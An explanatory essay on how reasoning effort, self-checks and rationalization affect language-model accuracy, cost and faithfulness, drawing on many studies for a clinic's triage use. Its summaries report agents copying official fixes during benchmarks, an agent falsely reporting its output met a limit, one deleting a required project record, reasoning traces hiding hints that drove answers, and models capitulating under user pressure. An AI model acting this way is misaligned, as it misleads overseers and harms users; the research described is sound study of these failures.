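### Measuring the rates on a real task

A clinic can apply the break-even test to its own messages, but it will struggle to measure the fix rate. If its model sorts 180 of 200 test messages correctly, only 20 are left to fix. If a second look fixes 5 of those, the measured fix rate is 25%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. At a break rate of 3%, the break-even accuracy would lie between about 75% and 94%, so the clinic couldn't tell whether a second look helps a model that is 90% accurate. It would do better to collect more of the messages the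 model gets wrong, measure the fix rate on those, and apply that rate to its ordinary mix of messages.

The formula also treats all errors as equal. If breaking a right answer does *k* times as much harm as fixing a wrong one prevents, the condition becomes

a < r / (r + kb)

Gemini 3 Pro Preview corrects 25% of its wrong answers and spoils 3.5% of its right ones, so its break-even accuracy is about 88% when *k* is 1. The break-even falls to about 70% if spoiling an answer does three times as much harm as correcting one does good, and rises to about 96% if it does a third as much.

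In triage, wrongly lowering a message's urgency does more harm than wrongly raising it, so a clinic could let the second look raise urgency but never lower it. That might reduce overall accuracy, since false alarms would go uncorrected, but it would prevent the second look from downgrading an emergency that the model had recognised the first time.

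## Is further reasoning a check or a justification?

Most of the re-checks that Long and colleagues counted left the earlier result unchanged. The model may have really tested those results, or it may have been unable to reject them. Clinic staff who read the reasoning need to know which, because a confirmation should reassure them only if the model would have rejected a wrong answer.

### Checks, repetition and rationalization

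Suppose a model works out a child's dose as 15 mg per kilogram times 20 kilograms, or 300 mg. It might then multiply the numbers again, which is a check if it would have corrected a first result of 3,000 mg. It might instead write "so the dose is 300 mg" twice more, which is repetition and only wastes time and tokens. Or it might add that 300 mg is a common dose for a child of this size, which is rationalization if it would have written the same about 3,000 mg. Unlike repetition, rationalization gives the reader a new reason to believe the answer.

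The value of a check depends on how often wrong answers pass it. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and a check passes 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Then 88% of the answers that pass are right. If the check passes 95% of both, 80% of the answers that pass are right, the same as with no check.

Researchers have three main ways to tell whether further reasoning is a check or a justification. They can read the answer from the model's internal activity before the model writes it, or cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer. Both methods show when the answer settled. But a settled answer could still have been open to correction, so researchers also plant errors to see whether the model catches them.

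### Reading the answer from internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers called probes to predict from these activations which of four options a model would finally choose, whether or not that choice was correct. They tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks.

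Goodfire's research summary, *Reasoning Theater*, reports that probes using activations from a single token were right at most 31.85% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The successful probes combined activations from all the text so far and learned which parts to weight most. On MMLU, a test that consists largely of recall questions, the best probe was right 87.98% of the time, averaged over every position in the trace, including the beginning.

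Boppana and colleagues compared the probes with two other methods. In one, they interrupted the model and made it answer at once. In the other, they gave the trace so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the text had indicated an answer yet. On MMLU, the probes and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while Gemini could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

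To measure the contrast, the researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose during the trace. A gap near zero means they rose together, so the text revealed the answer about as fast as the probe did. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker.

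Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces illustrate the difference. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option more than 90% from the first step, yet in the trace the model said it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe at first favoured the Python 2 answer, and its confidence in that answer rose to 90% as the model worked through the options. At step 38 the model considered how the two versions differ, and the probe's prediction changed along with the text. A reader who saw only the traces might have thought both showed careful deliberation.

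Phrases such as "wait" are some evidence that a model's answer is in doubt. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These traces contained a change of course or sudden realization about once in 50 steps, compared with once in 22 steps in the others. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but the difference between these rates is only a little over twofold. The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction, while gpt-oss's tended to come before them, and these patterns changed with the time window the researchers used. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the answer was in doubt at the point where the model wrote "wait".

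A real check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, so an answer that settles early doesn't prove that the later reasoning is rationalization. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, this cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. The lost accuracy may include mistakes that later reasoning would have corrected, but the probe may also have misjudged which answer the model was heading toward.

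Whether a question is easy depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started with near-chance accuracy and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. As models improve, they may be able to answer more of a clinic's routine questions from recall, in which case most of the written reasoning would come after the model had settled on an answer.

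### The text after the answer

Cutting the trace short requires no access to activations. Min and colleagues asked five open-weight models for a trial answer after each reasoning step and found the earliest step at which the trial answer matched the model's final answer. They count the 41 to 52% of tokens after this step as redundant.

That count probably overstates the waste. If a model's trial answers are B, D, D, B, everything after the first B counts as redundant, even though the model switched to D and needed more reasoning to return to B.

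Min and colleagues' follow-up shows that later text can matter. On average, the first trial answer in which the model was more than 95% confident was wrong 44% of the time, and in 42% of those cases the full trace reached the right one. For the first trial answer the model gave three times in a row, the figures were 64% and 55%. These averages imply that stopping at the first confident answer would have lost a right answer in roughly a fifth of cases, and stopping after three identical answers in about a third. It is therefore hard to tell whether repetition is harmless until the trace has ended.

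### When the reasoning does the work

Defenders of longer reasoning can use these results to argue that rationalization happens mainly on easy questions, where the answer is usually right anyway and the extra text does little harm. Most of the problems Min and colleagues used were hard mathematics and science, and the models often needed the later steps to reach the right answer. DeepSeek-R1's answers to the science questions also formed gradually as it wrote out its reasoning.

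In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) collected 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models, some trained to reason at length and some not, on six tests. GPT-4o labelled each trace for nine kinds of behaviour and several kinds of failure, such as an invalid inference. On a set of maths problems, the reasoning models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of traces with at least one failure, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary models. On a test of logical arguments, the reasoning models did so in only 11.1% of such traces, compared with 24.5% for the ordinary models. The researchers suggest that quickly recognising an argument's form helps more on this test than extended work does.

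For each behaviour, they calculated how much more often the answer was right when the behaviour was present:

lift = P(correct, if present) − P(correct, if absent)

Self-correction had a lift of 12.4 percentage points on text questions. In a separate comparison of repeated attempts at the same maths problems, Qwen3-4B was right 26.7 points more often when it corrected itself. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had found that a smaller, older model was right less often when it changed course, so the direction of the effect may depend on the model and on what counts as a correction. In one model family tested on maths problems with images, the lift fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion.

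The results for expressed doubt were different. Depending on the test, it appeared in 25 to 85% of the reasoning models' traces and 4 to 28% of the others', so training had made it three to seven times as common. Yet its lift was −13.9 points on text questions and −16.1 on questions with images. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem by the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, the lift was only +0.6 points. Doubt therefore seems to be mainly a sign that the question is hard. This fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that reconsideration is more common when the answer is unsettled, since models also get more of those questions wrong.

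Doubt didn't rule out rationalization either. In text models, both doubt and self-correction were more common in traces that GPT-4o labelled as rationalization than in traces it labelled as sound.

These are correlations, and GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling, which may have influenced its judgement. The risk is greatest for confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning, a behaviour with one of the highest lifts. When GPT-4o judged that a text model's confidence matched its reasoning, the answer was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% otherwise. A judge who knows that an answer is wrong may easily decide that the model was too confident. Labels for doubt seem less affected, because they depend mostly on the words in the trace.

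### Planting an error

A model can need its reasoning to reach an answer and still be poor at catching mistakes in it. Planted errors test this directly. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, made small random changes to the numbers in reasoning steps and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They tested each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

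score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

The second test is needed because earlier steps that already support the same answer can make an important step look unimportant. The researchers called a step decorative if its score was 0.005 or less, meaning it moved the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. On a set of competition maths problems, about 35% of the steps in Kimi K2.6's traces and nearly 60% of those in Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification.

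In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a self-verification step but left the step correct. The model ignored the step and gave a wrong answer. In another example, the model followed the correct step and reached the right answer. Both steps read as checks, but only the second affected the answer. However, the scores can't distinguish repetition from rationalization, because neither changes the model's answer.

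Larger planted errors are often harder for models to recover from. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) began models' traces with text that was empty rambling, concerned an unrelated question, solved a slightly different question, or reached a wrong answer. For example, a model asked to solve a polynomial might be given a trace that began by discussing photosynthesis. They left the trace open so the model could change direction. They used distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

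When the researchers asked whether such text was helpful, most models recognised every kind except the wrong solutions. When the same text appeared in their own traces, accuracy fell for all four kinds, by up to 92% of its original level. Larger models were better at recognising irrelevant text but worse at recovering from short pieces of it. The smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times the largest model's.

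The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after short irrelevant openings. In 29 of them, the model had paused to re-evaluate at least once, but only within the irrelevant line of reasoning. It might, for example, check its claims about photosynthesis without noticing that the question was about a polynomial. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was a wrong solution or a full solution to the wrong question. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy in these two cases. An instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

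Current commercial models may recover much better. In *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested reviews on both planted errors and a model's own mistakes. Their questions asked for a percentage that the model could calculate from two counts in a set of records. They gave the model a draft with two counts and a proposed answer, altered each part separately, and asked for a review.

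When given 64 tokens for review, a small Gemma 4 model corrected at least 47 of 48 drafts that had the right counts but the wrong answer. When the counts were wrong too, it corrected only 5 or 6, depending on the wording of the request. In these short reviews, it mostly redid the division and rarely went back to the records. With 320 tokens, it corrected 24 or 31 of the drafts with wrong counts and a wrong answer. The model also reviewed 136 drafts in which a model had chosen a wrong denominator on its own. With 160 tokens, it corrected 60 of them after a general request to check the calculation and 45 after a specific instruction to take the counts from the records again.

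The larger Gemma 4 31B corrected every draft in the same task when it had 320 tokens. On harder records with several stages, however, it often repeated the altered counts despite being told to extract them again. A hasty review can also discard correct answers. Qwen3-14B reviewed 63 correct drafts on questions it could solve from scratch. A review that was supposed to return to the source finished within 40 tokens and lost the right answer in 61 of them. A general review of the same drafts, with up to 1,024 tokens, lost it in 7.

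A medication assistant could fail in the same way. If it copies a child's weight as 30 kg instead of 20 and then multiplies correctly, a review that starts from the written weight will confirm the wrong dose. The clinic can test for this without seeing the reasoning trace, by altering one figure in each of 100 correct drafts and counting how many of the errors the model catches. The test should also include unaltered drafts, because a model that flags every draft would catch every planted error.

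### Does the trace disclose what drove the answer?

A model's reasoning may leave out what determined its answer, even when the answer is right. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain option. If the hint changes the answer but the model never mentions it in its reasoning, the reasons it gives are at best incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a 2025 Anthropic study found that reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 disclosed some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

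That paper also describes later work that tested 12 open-weight reasoning models by counting hint-related keywords separately in the reasoning and the final answer. By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 87.5% of cases, but in their answers in only 28.6%. The measure is crude because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. But if the gap is even roughly right, a deployer who sees only final answers will miss most of the cases in which a hint influenced the answer.

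More careful measures give different results. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated judge rated 69.7% of cases as faithful and another method rated 82.6% as faithful. The gap was largest, at 43 points, for hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user. Models acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule, and the rates varied widely between model families.

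Social pressure is common in medicine. If a referral letter suggests migraine, a model may agree because of the letter and then list the patient's symptoms as its reasons. A clinician who read that list would think that two independent assessments had reached the same diagnosis. The clinic could check whether the letter influenced the model by sending it the same case with the suggestion removed.

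### What reviewers make of a trace

Many deployers rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes, and a long trace may make that person less critical. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and maths problems. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. Five groups of 25 saw different kinds of explanation:

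| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's table, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without the trace, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The trace did help people recognise right answers, but a clinic employs a reviewer mainly to stop wrong ones, and the trace didn't help with that. People accepted errors most often when they saw an argument written afterwards to defend the answer, the purest form of rationalization in the study. However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers,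 so the differences in how often they accepted them could be due to chance.

People were poor judges of whether a trace had helped them. When participants rated the trace as helpful, they accepted more answers than when they rated it as unhelpful (86.7% compared with 35.6%) but judged fewer of them correctly (55.8% compared with 66.7%). In *Critical or Compliant?*, too, readers' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when its reasoning contained an error.

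Palod and colleagues didn't vary the length of the traces, so their study can't show that longer ones persuade more. *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display reasoning, found that some participants became more doubtful after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitation. Most of the others linked their trust to how well they understood the trace. A longer trace also takes longer to read, which matters when a clinician has a queue of messages to approve.

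In the table, the rate of accepted errors was lowest with arguments on both sides. A clinic could therefore have the model write the best case against its answer and show the reviewer both that and the case in favor. The extra tokens would give the reviewer something to test, but the clinic would first need to confirm the benefit with its own staff and cases.

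## What changes when the effort setting is raised or lowered

The effort setting changes more than reconsideration, so its effects have to be measured together. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (October 2026), the broadest study of these combined effects, compared the effort levels of eight models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, and the open-weight GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

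Two of the four benchmarks require a single response. One has 30 problems from a 2026 maths competition, which each model attempted ten times per effort level, and the other has 198 graduate-level science questions, with four attempts each. In the other two, the model works as an agent over many steps. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, and the researchers took 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in which the agent fixes or extends real software. They ran each agent task only once per level because the study already cost about $14,000 at list prices.

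The table gives accuracy at low effort and at the highest level tested, which was xhigh for the GPT and Claude models and max for the other two.

| Model | Maths | Science | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 81.8% → 90.0% | 49.4% → 70.8% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 91.0% → 93.1% | 76.4% → 82.0% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3% → 97.3% | 78.8% → 90.0% | 57.3% → 75.3% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
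| Inkling | 77.7% → 94.3% | 65.3% → 87.9% | 31.5% → 37.1% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% → 90.7% | 84.2% → 94.3% | 77.5% → 73.0% | 54.5% → 70.5% |

Higher effort usually improved results, often by a lot on the maths problems. GPT-5.6 Sol gained least, partly because it already did so well at low effort. Scores fell in two cases, both by only a few tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, solved 25 of the 44 software tasks at low effort and 22 at xhigh, but with so few tasks, its true success rate at either level could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower than measured.

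### Tasks solved at low effort and lost at high

The averages don't show that individual task results change in both directions. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had failed before and failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest.

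Such losses can occur by chance, so they don't show that higher effort made those tasks harder for the model. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks at low effort and a 70% chance at high effort. If it tries each task once at each level, higher effort will on average gain it 28 tasks (0.4 × 0.7) and lose it 18 (0.6 × 0.3). If effort made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's results, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would still occur about 58% of the time.

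The researchers acknowledge that some of the losses are due to chance. To see how many would persist across repeated runs, they analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks that other researchers had run four times at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run solved it at the lower level and all four runs failed at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 going from high to xhigh, while GLM-5.2 gained 18 and lost 8 going from high to max.

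Four runs reduce the effect of chance but don't remove it. A model with a 25% chance of solving a task on each run at both effort levels would appear to lose that task about 22% of the time under this stricter rule. The researchers found reversals at rates comparable to chance, so they describe them as observed reversals and not as evidence that success rates fell.

A user who gets only one run should prefer the effort level with the better chance of success, because nobody can know beforehand which tasks that level will do worse on. This holds despite the objection that "in expectation, higher effort helps, but no user receives the expectation." A deployer would need about 60 runs at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one task's success rate from 90% to 70%. It is more practical to test a group of similar cases, such as all messages about chest pain, and compare the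 group's success rates at each level.

### A service whose value the buyer can't judge

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* treats effort as a credence good, which is something buyers can't fully judge even after they have bought it. For example, a car's owner can see that it runs after a repair, but not whether the mechanic needed to replace so many parts. Similarly, a user picks an effort level before knowing how hard the task is, and a correct answer doesn't show whether a lower level would have produced it too. Running the task again to find out usually costs more than the information is worth.

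Higher effort was unnecessary on tasks that a model solved at every level, but it still raised the cost. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. Going from low to xhigh more typically multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3 for Claude Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench.

Much of the extra cost comes from processing the same text repeatedly. An agent calls the model once per step, and each call includes the task history so far, so every added step makes later ones more expensive. On the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, its average number of calls rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh. The cost of input text rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task, and the total cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

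Turning reasoning off can also increase costs. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna got the same results with reasoning set to "none" as at low effort, but it averaged 21.5 calls instead of 5.4 and cost 4.6 times as much.

Hu and Wang described effort as a ceiling, but in this study it behaved more like a multiplier. The tasks may explain the difference, because an agent in a software project can always open another file or run another test, unlike a model doing easy arithmetic.

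The researchers also put a price on waiting, using the average US wage of $33.54 an hour:

total cost = model charges + (tokens written ÷ tokens per second) × wage per second

Under this formula, GPT-5.6 Sol's cost at xhigh rises from $1.24 to $4.62. The formula assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works, which is reasonable for a nurse with a patient on the phone but not for a programmer who leaves the agent running over lunch.

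The comparison with a credence good fits a single user better than a deployer. A clinic with 200 labelled messages can measure the average accuracy gain from high effort, even if it never learns whether a particular answer needed it. Making providers' reasoning charges verifiable, as the study recommends, would help with a separate problem, since a buyer can't currently check that it received the reasoning it paid for.

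### More checking and more looking up

On the software tasks, all eight models also checked their work more at their highest effort level than at their lowest, both on tasks they solved at both levels and on tasks they failed at both. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs, and counted those in which an agent planned a check, ran one or confirmed a result. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on the tasks it solved at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on those it failed at both.

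The increase on solved tasks suggests that much of the extra checking was unnecessary. But the comparison leaves out the tasks whose result changed between levels, the only ones where extra checking could have made the difference, so it can't show how often a check made a task succeed or fail.

Two individual runs show how checking can fail. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the grading program found that it didn't. The model's low-effort run passed. In the other, GLM-5.2 at max effort rewrote a software project's history while cleaning it up, deleting a record that the task required it to keep. It checked its work more often than in its successful lower-effort run, but evidently didn't check whether the record was still there.

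The agents also looked up existing answers more often at higher effort. SWE-Bench Pro uses real problems that programmers have already solved, and its original version includes each project's history, where an agent can sometimes find the solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at xhigh. In one task, it wrote its own solution, found the official one, replaced its work with a copy and confirmed that the two files were identical. That run cost $1.00. With reasoning off, it had solved the same task for $0.19 without looking up the fix.

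The researchers then made a corrected version, used in the table above, that removed the history and blocked most internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to find answers online in 68.2% of tasks at xhigh effort, compared with 9.1% at low, but could no longer get them. Its success rate was 59.1% at both levels, whereas in the original version it had risen from 61.4% at low to 77.3% at xhigh. All eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower in the corrected version at their highest effort level, though Kimi K3, Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Flash still gained a lot from higher effort.

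A clinic could make the same mistake when it compares effort settings. If it tests a model on old patient records that include a later letter with the final diagnosis, the model may score better at high effort because it is more likely to find the letter. The clinic would then pay for an advantage that disappears with new patients. It should remove everything written after the point when the model would have had to answer.

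### What laddering saved

In this study, laddering, which retries at high effort only after a failed check, saved money compared with always using the highest level. The median saving across the eight models was 25.3% on the maths problems, 41.5% on the science questions and 15.5% on the corrected software tasks. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved more tasks with laddering, but only four of them cost less. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% while its cost fell by 30.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost rose by 88.3%, because each retry adds to the cost of the failed first attempt.

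Laddering allows two attempts and the fixed level allows one, so the researchers also used the DeepSWE results to compare laddering with two attempts at the same level. In both cases, the second attempt happens only if the first fails. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
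| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

Laddering saves money, but starting at high effort solved more tasks for all five models in this comparison. For GPT-5.6 Sol, using xhigh for both attempts solved 3.1 more tasks in every 100 and cost $2.25 more per task, or about $72 for each extra success. A shop would probably not pay that, but a hospital might if each failure could injure a patient. Like the study's other laddering results, these figures assume a perfect check.

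### Where extra effort helps one task and hurts another

Other tests show larger differences between models in the effect of raising effort. In *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model sees pictures taken inside a simulated machine and has to work out what someone did to the controls outside. For example, one scene shows balloons, balls and pendulums in a vehicle cabin, and the model must infer how the vehicle moved at each of six steps. The answer counts only if all six steps are right. On the same 200 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%.

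Chance would seldom produce a fall from 31 correct answers to 16, but the cause is less clear. Lin and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may draw the model's attention to more details in the pictures, which it then misreads. Longer traces may also have reached the initial token limit more often, because it was the same at both effort levels, though the researchers made another call to get an answer when one was missing.

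Effort also seemed to affect scores differently from scene to scene. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on a scene with pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on one with light passing through a strained material. Each scene had only ten questions, so the fall of two answers could easily be chance, though the rise of six is less likely to be.

Researchers can also design tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned for longer. The researchers therefore built five kinds of task to look for conditions under which accuracy would fall, and for some models it did. These tasks show that the problem exists but not how common it is in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for failures.

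Effort can also change how a model behaves towards people and other agents. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in small teams in which a scripted teammate caused a problem, such as by withholding a fact or demanding a bad deal. Each model was scored only on tasks it could solve alone. Compared with the models' default settings, high effort raised the overall scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On average, the models gained 8.4 points on taking the initiative and 6.9 on emotional intelligence.

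However, high effort lowered scores for handling conflict. In these tasks, the model has to agree on the split of resources with the highest combined value for the two sides, while a teammate insists on a different split and threatens to leave. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to the teammate in 90% of runs at its default setting and in 96% at high effort. In one negotiation over camping supplies, it proposed the best split, worth 39 points, and then accepted one worth 37.

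Giving in may not have been a serious error. When models gave in and reached a valid agreement, they still obtained 93% of the best combined value on average, and runs in which they held firm without fully succeeding did no better. But a clinic might want an assistant that is more attentive to patients without being more likely to give in when a patient insists on an unsuitable appointment. These results suggest that the clinic should test the two behaviors separately, since a better average could hide a decline in one of them.

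Models usually use tools more at higher effort, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was an exception. At high effort it wrote more tokens but used fewer tools, so it read less of the team's shared files and missed problems that nobody had pointed out. Its score for taking the initiative fell by 25.7 points. A longer trace in a clinic's log therefore doesn't prove that the model read more of the patient's record.

### The same question asked again

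A model that is right on average may still give different answers to the same question on different days. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with small changes in names, order or layout. The researchers ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four versions four times.

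GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of single questions correctly and passed this stricter test on 92.4% of families. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread evenly over all questions and runs, it would have passed about 70% of families (0.978^16). It did better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across the 18 models in the main comparison, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

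Higher effort made several models much more reliable. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 63.1% of families at low effort and 80.5% at high effort, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at max. At both the lower and higher settings, the models answered at least one question in almost every family at least once, so extra effort mainly helped them do reliably what they could already do sometimes. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8.0% of families with almost no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort alone provided 78% of that gain.

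The benefit of higher effort varied by model and type of question. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra passed only 2.5 points fewer families than at its highest level, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost at least 18 points. This is another reason to run a new effort sweep after every model change. For Gemini 4 Carbon, low effort lowered the score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3.1 points on questions about pictures. Kelly and colleagues found most of the remaining errors in the picture questions, where more reasoning can't do much if the model has misread the picture.

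This test measures whether a model is consistently right, so its score rises whenever accuracy does. A deployer can't tell from the score whether higher effort made the answers steadier or made more of them correct. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so failures are more common in the test than in ordinary work.

Among the 12 best models, most families with a failure had only one version that caused errors, and the model answered the other three correctly in all six runs. A clinic that tests "my chest feels tight when I climb stairs" therefore learns less than it might expect about how the model handles "climbing stairs makes my chest tight." When it runs an effort sweep, it should include several wordings of its most dangerous messages.

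### Long reasoning and inconsistent mistakes

If a model marks the same urgent message "routine" ten times out of ten, its error is consistent. If it marks the message "today" six times, "this week" twice and "routine" twice, its errors are mostly inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two kinds of error with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

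Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 when all the error comes from bias and 1 when all of it comes from variance. A model can improve and still become more incoherent. If the error from bias falls from 6 to 2 and the error from variance falls from 4 to 3, total error halves from 10 to 5, but incoherence rises from 40% to 60%.

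Researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, all from 2025, usually at least 30 times on each question. Errors were more incoherent on the questions that took the models longest. This is partly because those questions were harder, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. Errors were more incoherent in runs longer than the median for that question than in shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

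When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Deployers therefore may not get steadier answers by lowering effort. A trace that is long for its question and setting seems to be a warning sign, but a higher setting may reduce incoherence a little. The researchers suspect that larger budgets help models go back and correct errors, but they couldn't test this because providers don't disclose how their budgets work.

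A clinic could therefore flag answers that used far more tokens than answers to similar messages at the same effort level, and rerun them or send them to a nurse. It would need to test this first, because the study showed that errors in long runs were less consistent but did not show that long runs were wrong more often.

Running a question several times and combining the answers reduces only the inconsistent part of the error. When the researchers averaged the answer probabilities from several runs of o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of runs, while the bias stayed the same. A majority vote would help with the message that the model marks "today" six times out of ten, but not with the one it always marks "routine", where the agreement between runs might give staff false confidence.

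### The same question challenged

Users often question an answer, and a model should change it only if it was wrong. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested how ten models of that time responded to a challenge that gave no new information. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points. All ten were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Accuracy still fell because the models started with more right answers than wrong ones, and they often replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one.

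Models changed 27% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 57% when told "I don't think so, are you sure?" That was more than the 47% they changed when challenged by someone who claimed a doctorate in linguistics. GPT-4, among the steadiest models, changed 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 6 points.

Those models are long out of date, and a newer study of pressure also used small, older ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered, saw short messages from six invented colleagues, such as "I go with (B)", and answered again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the colleagues disagreed, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. When all six gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers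 that the models corrected rose from 32.7% to 51.5%.

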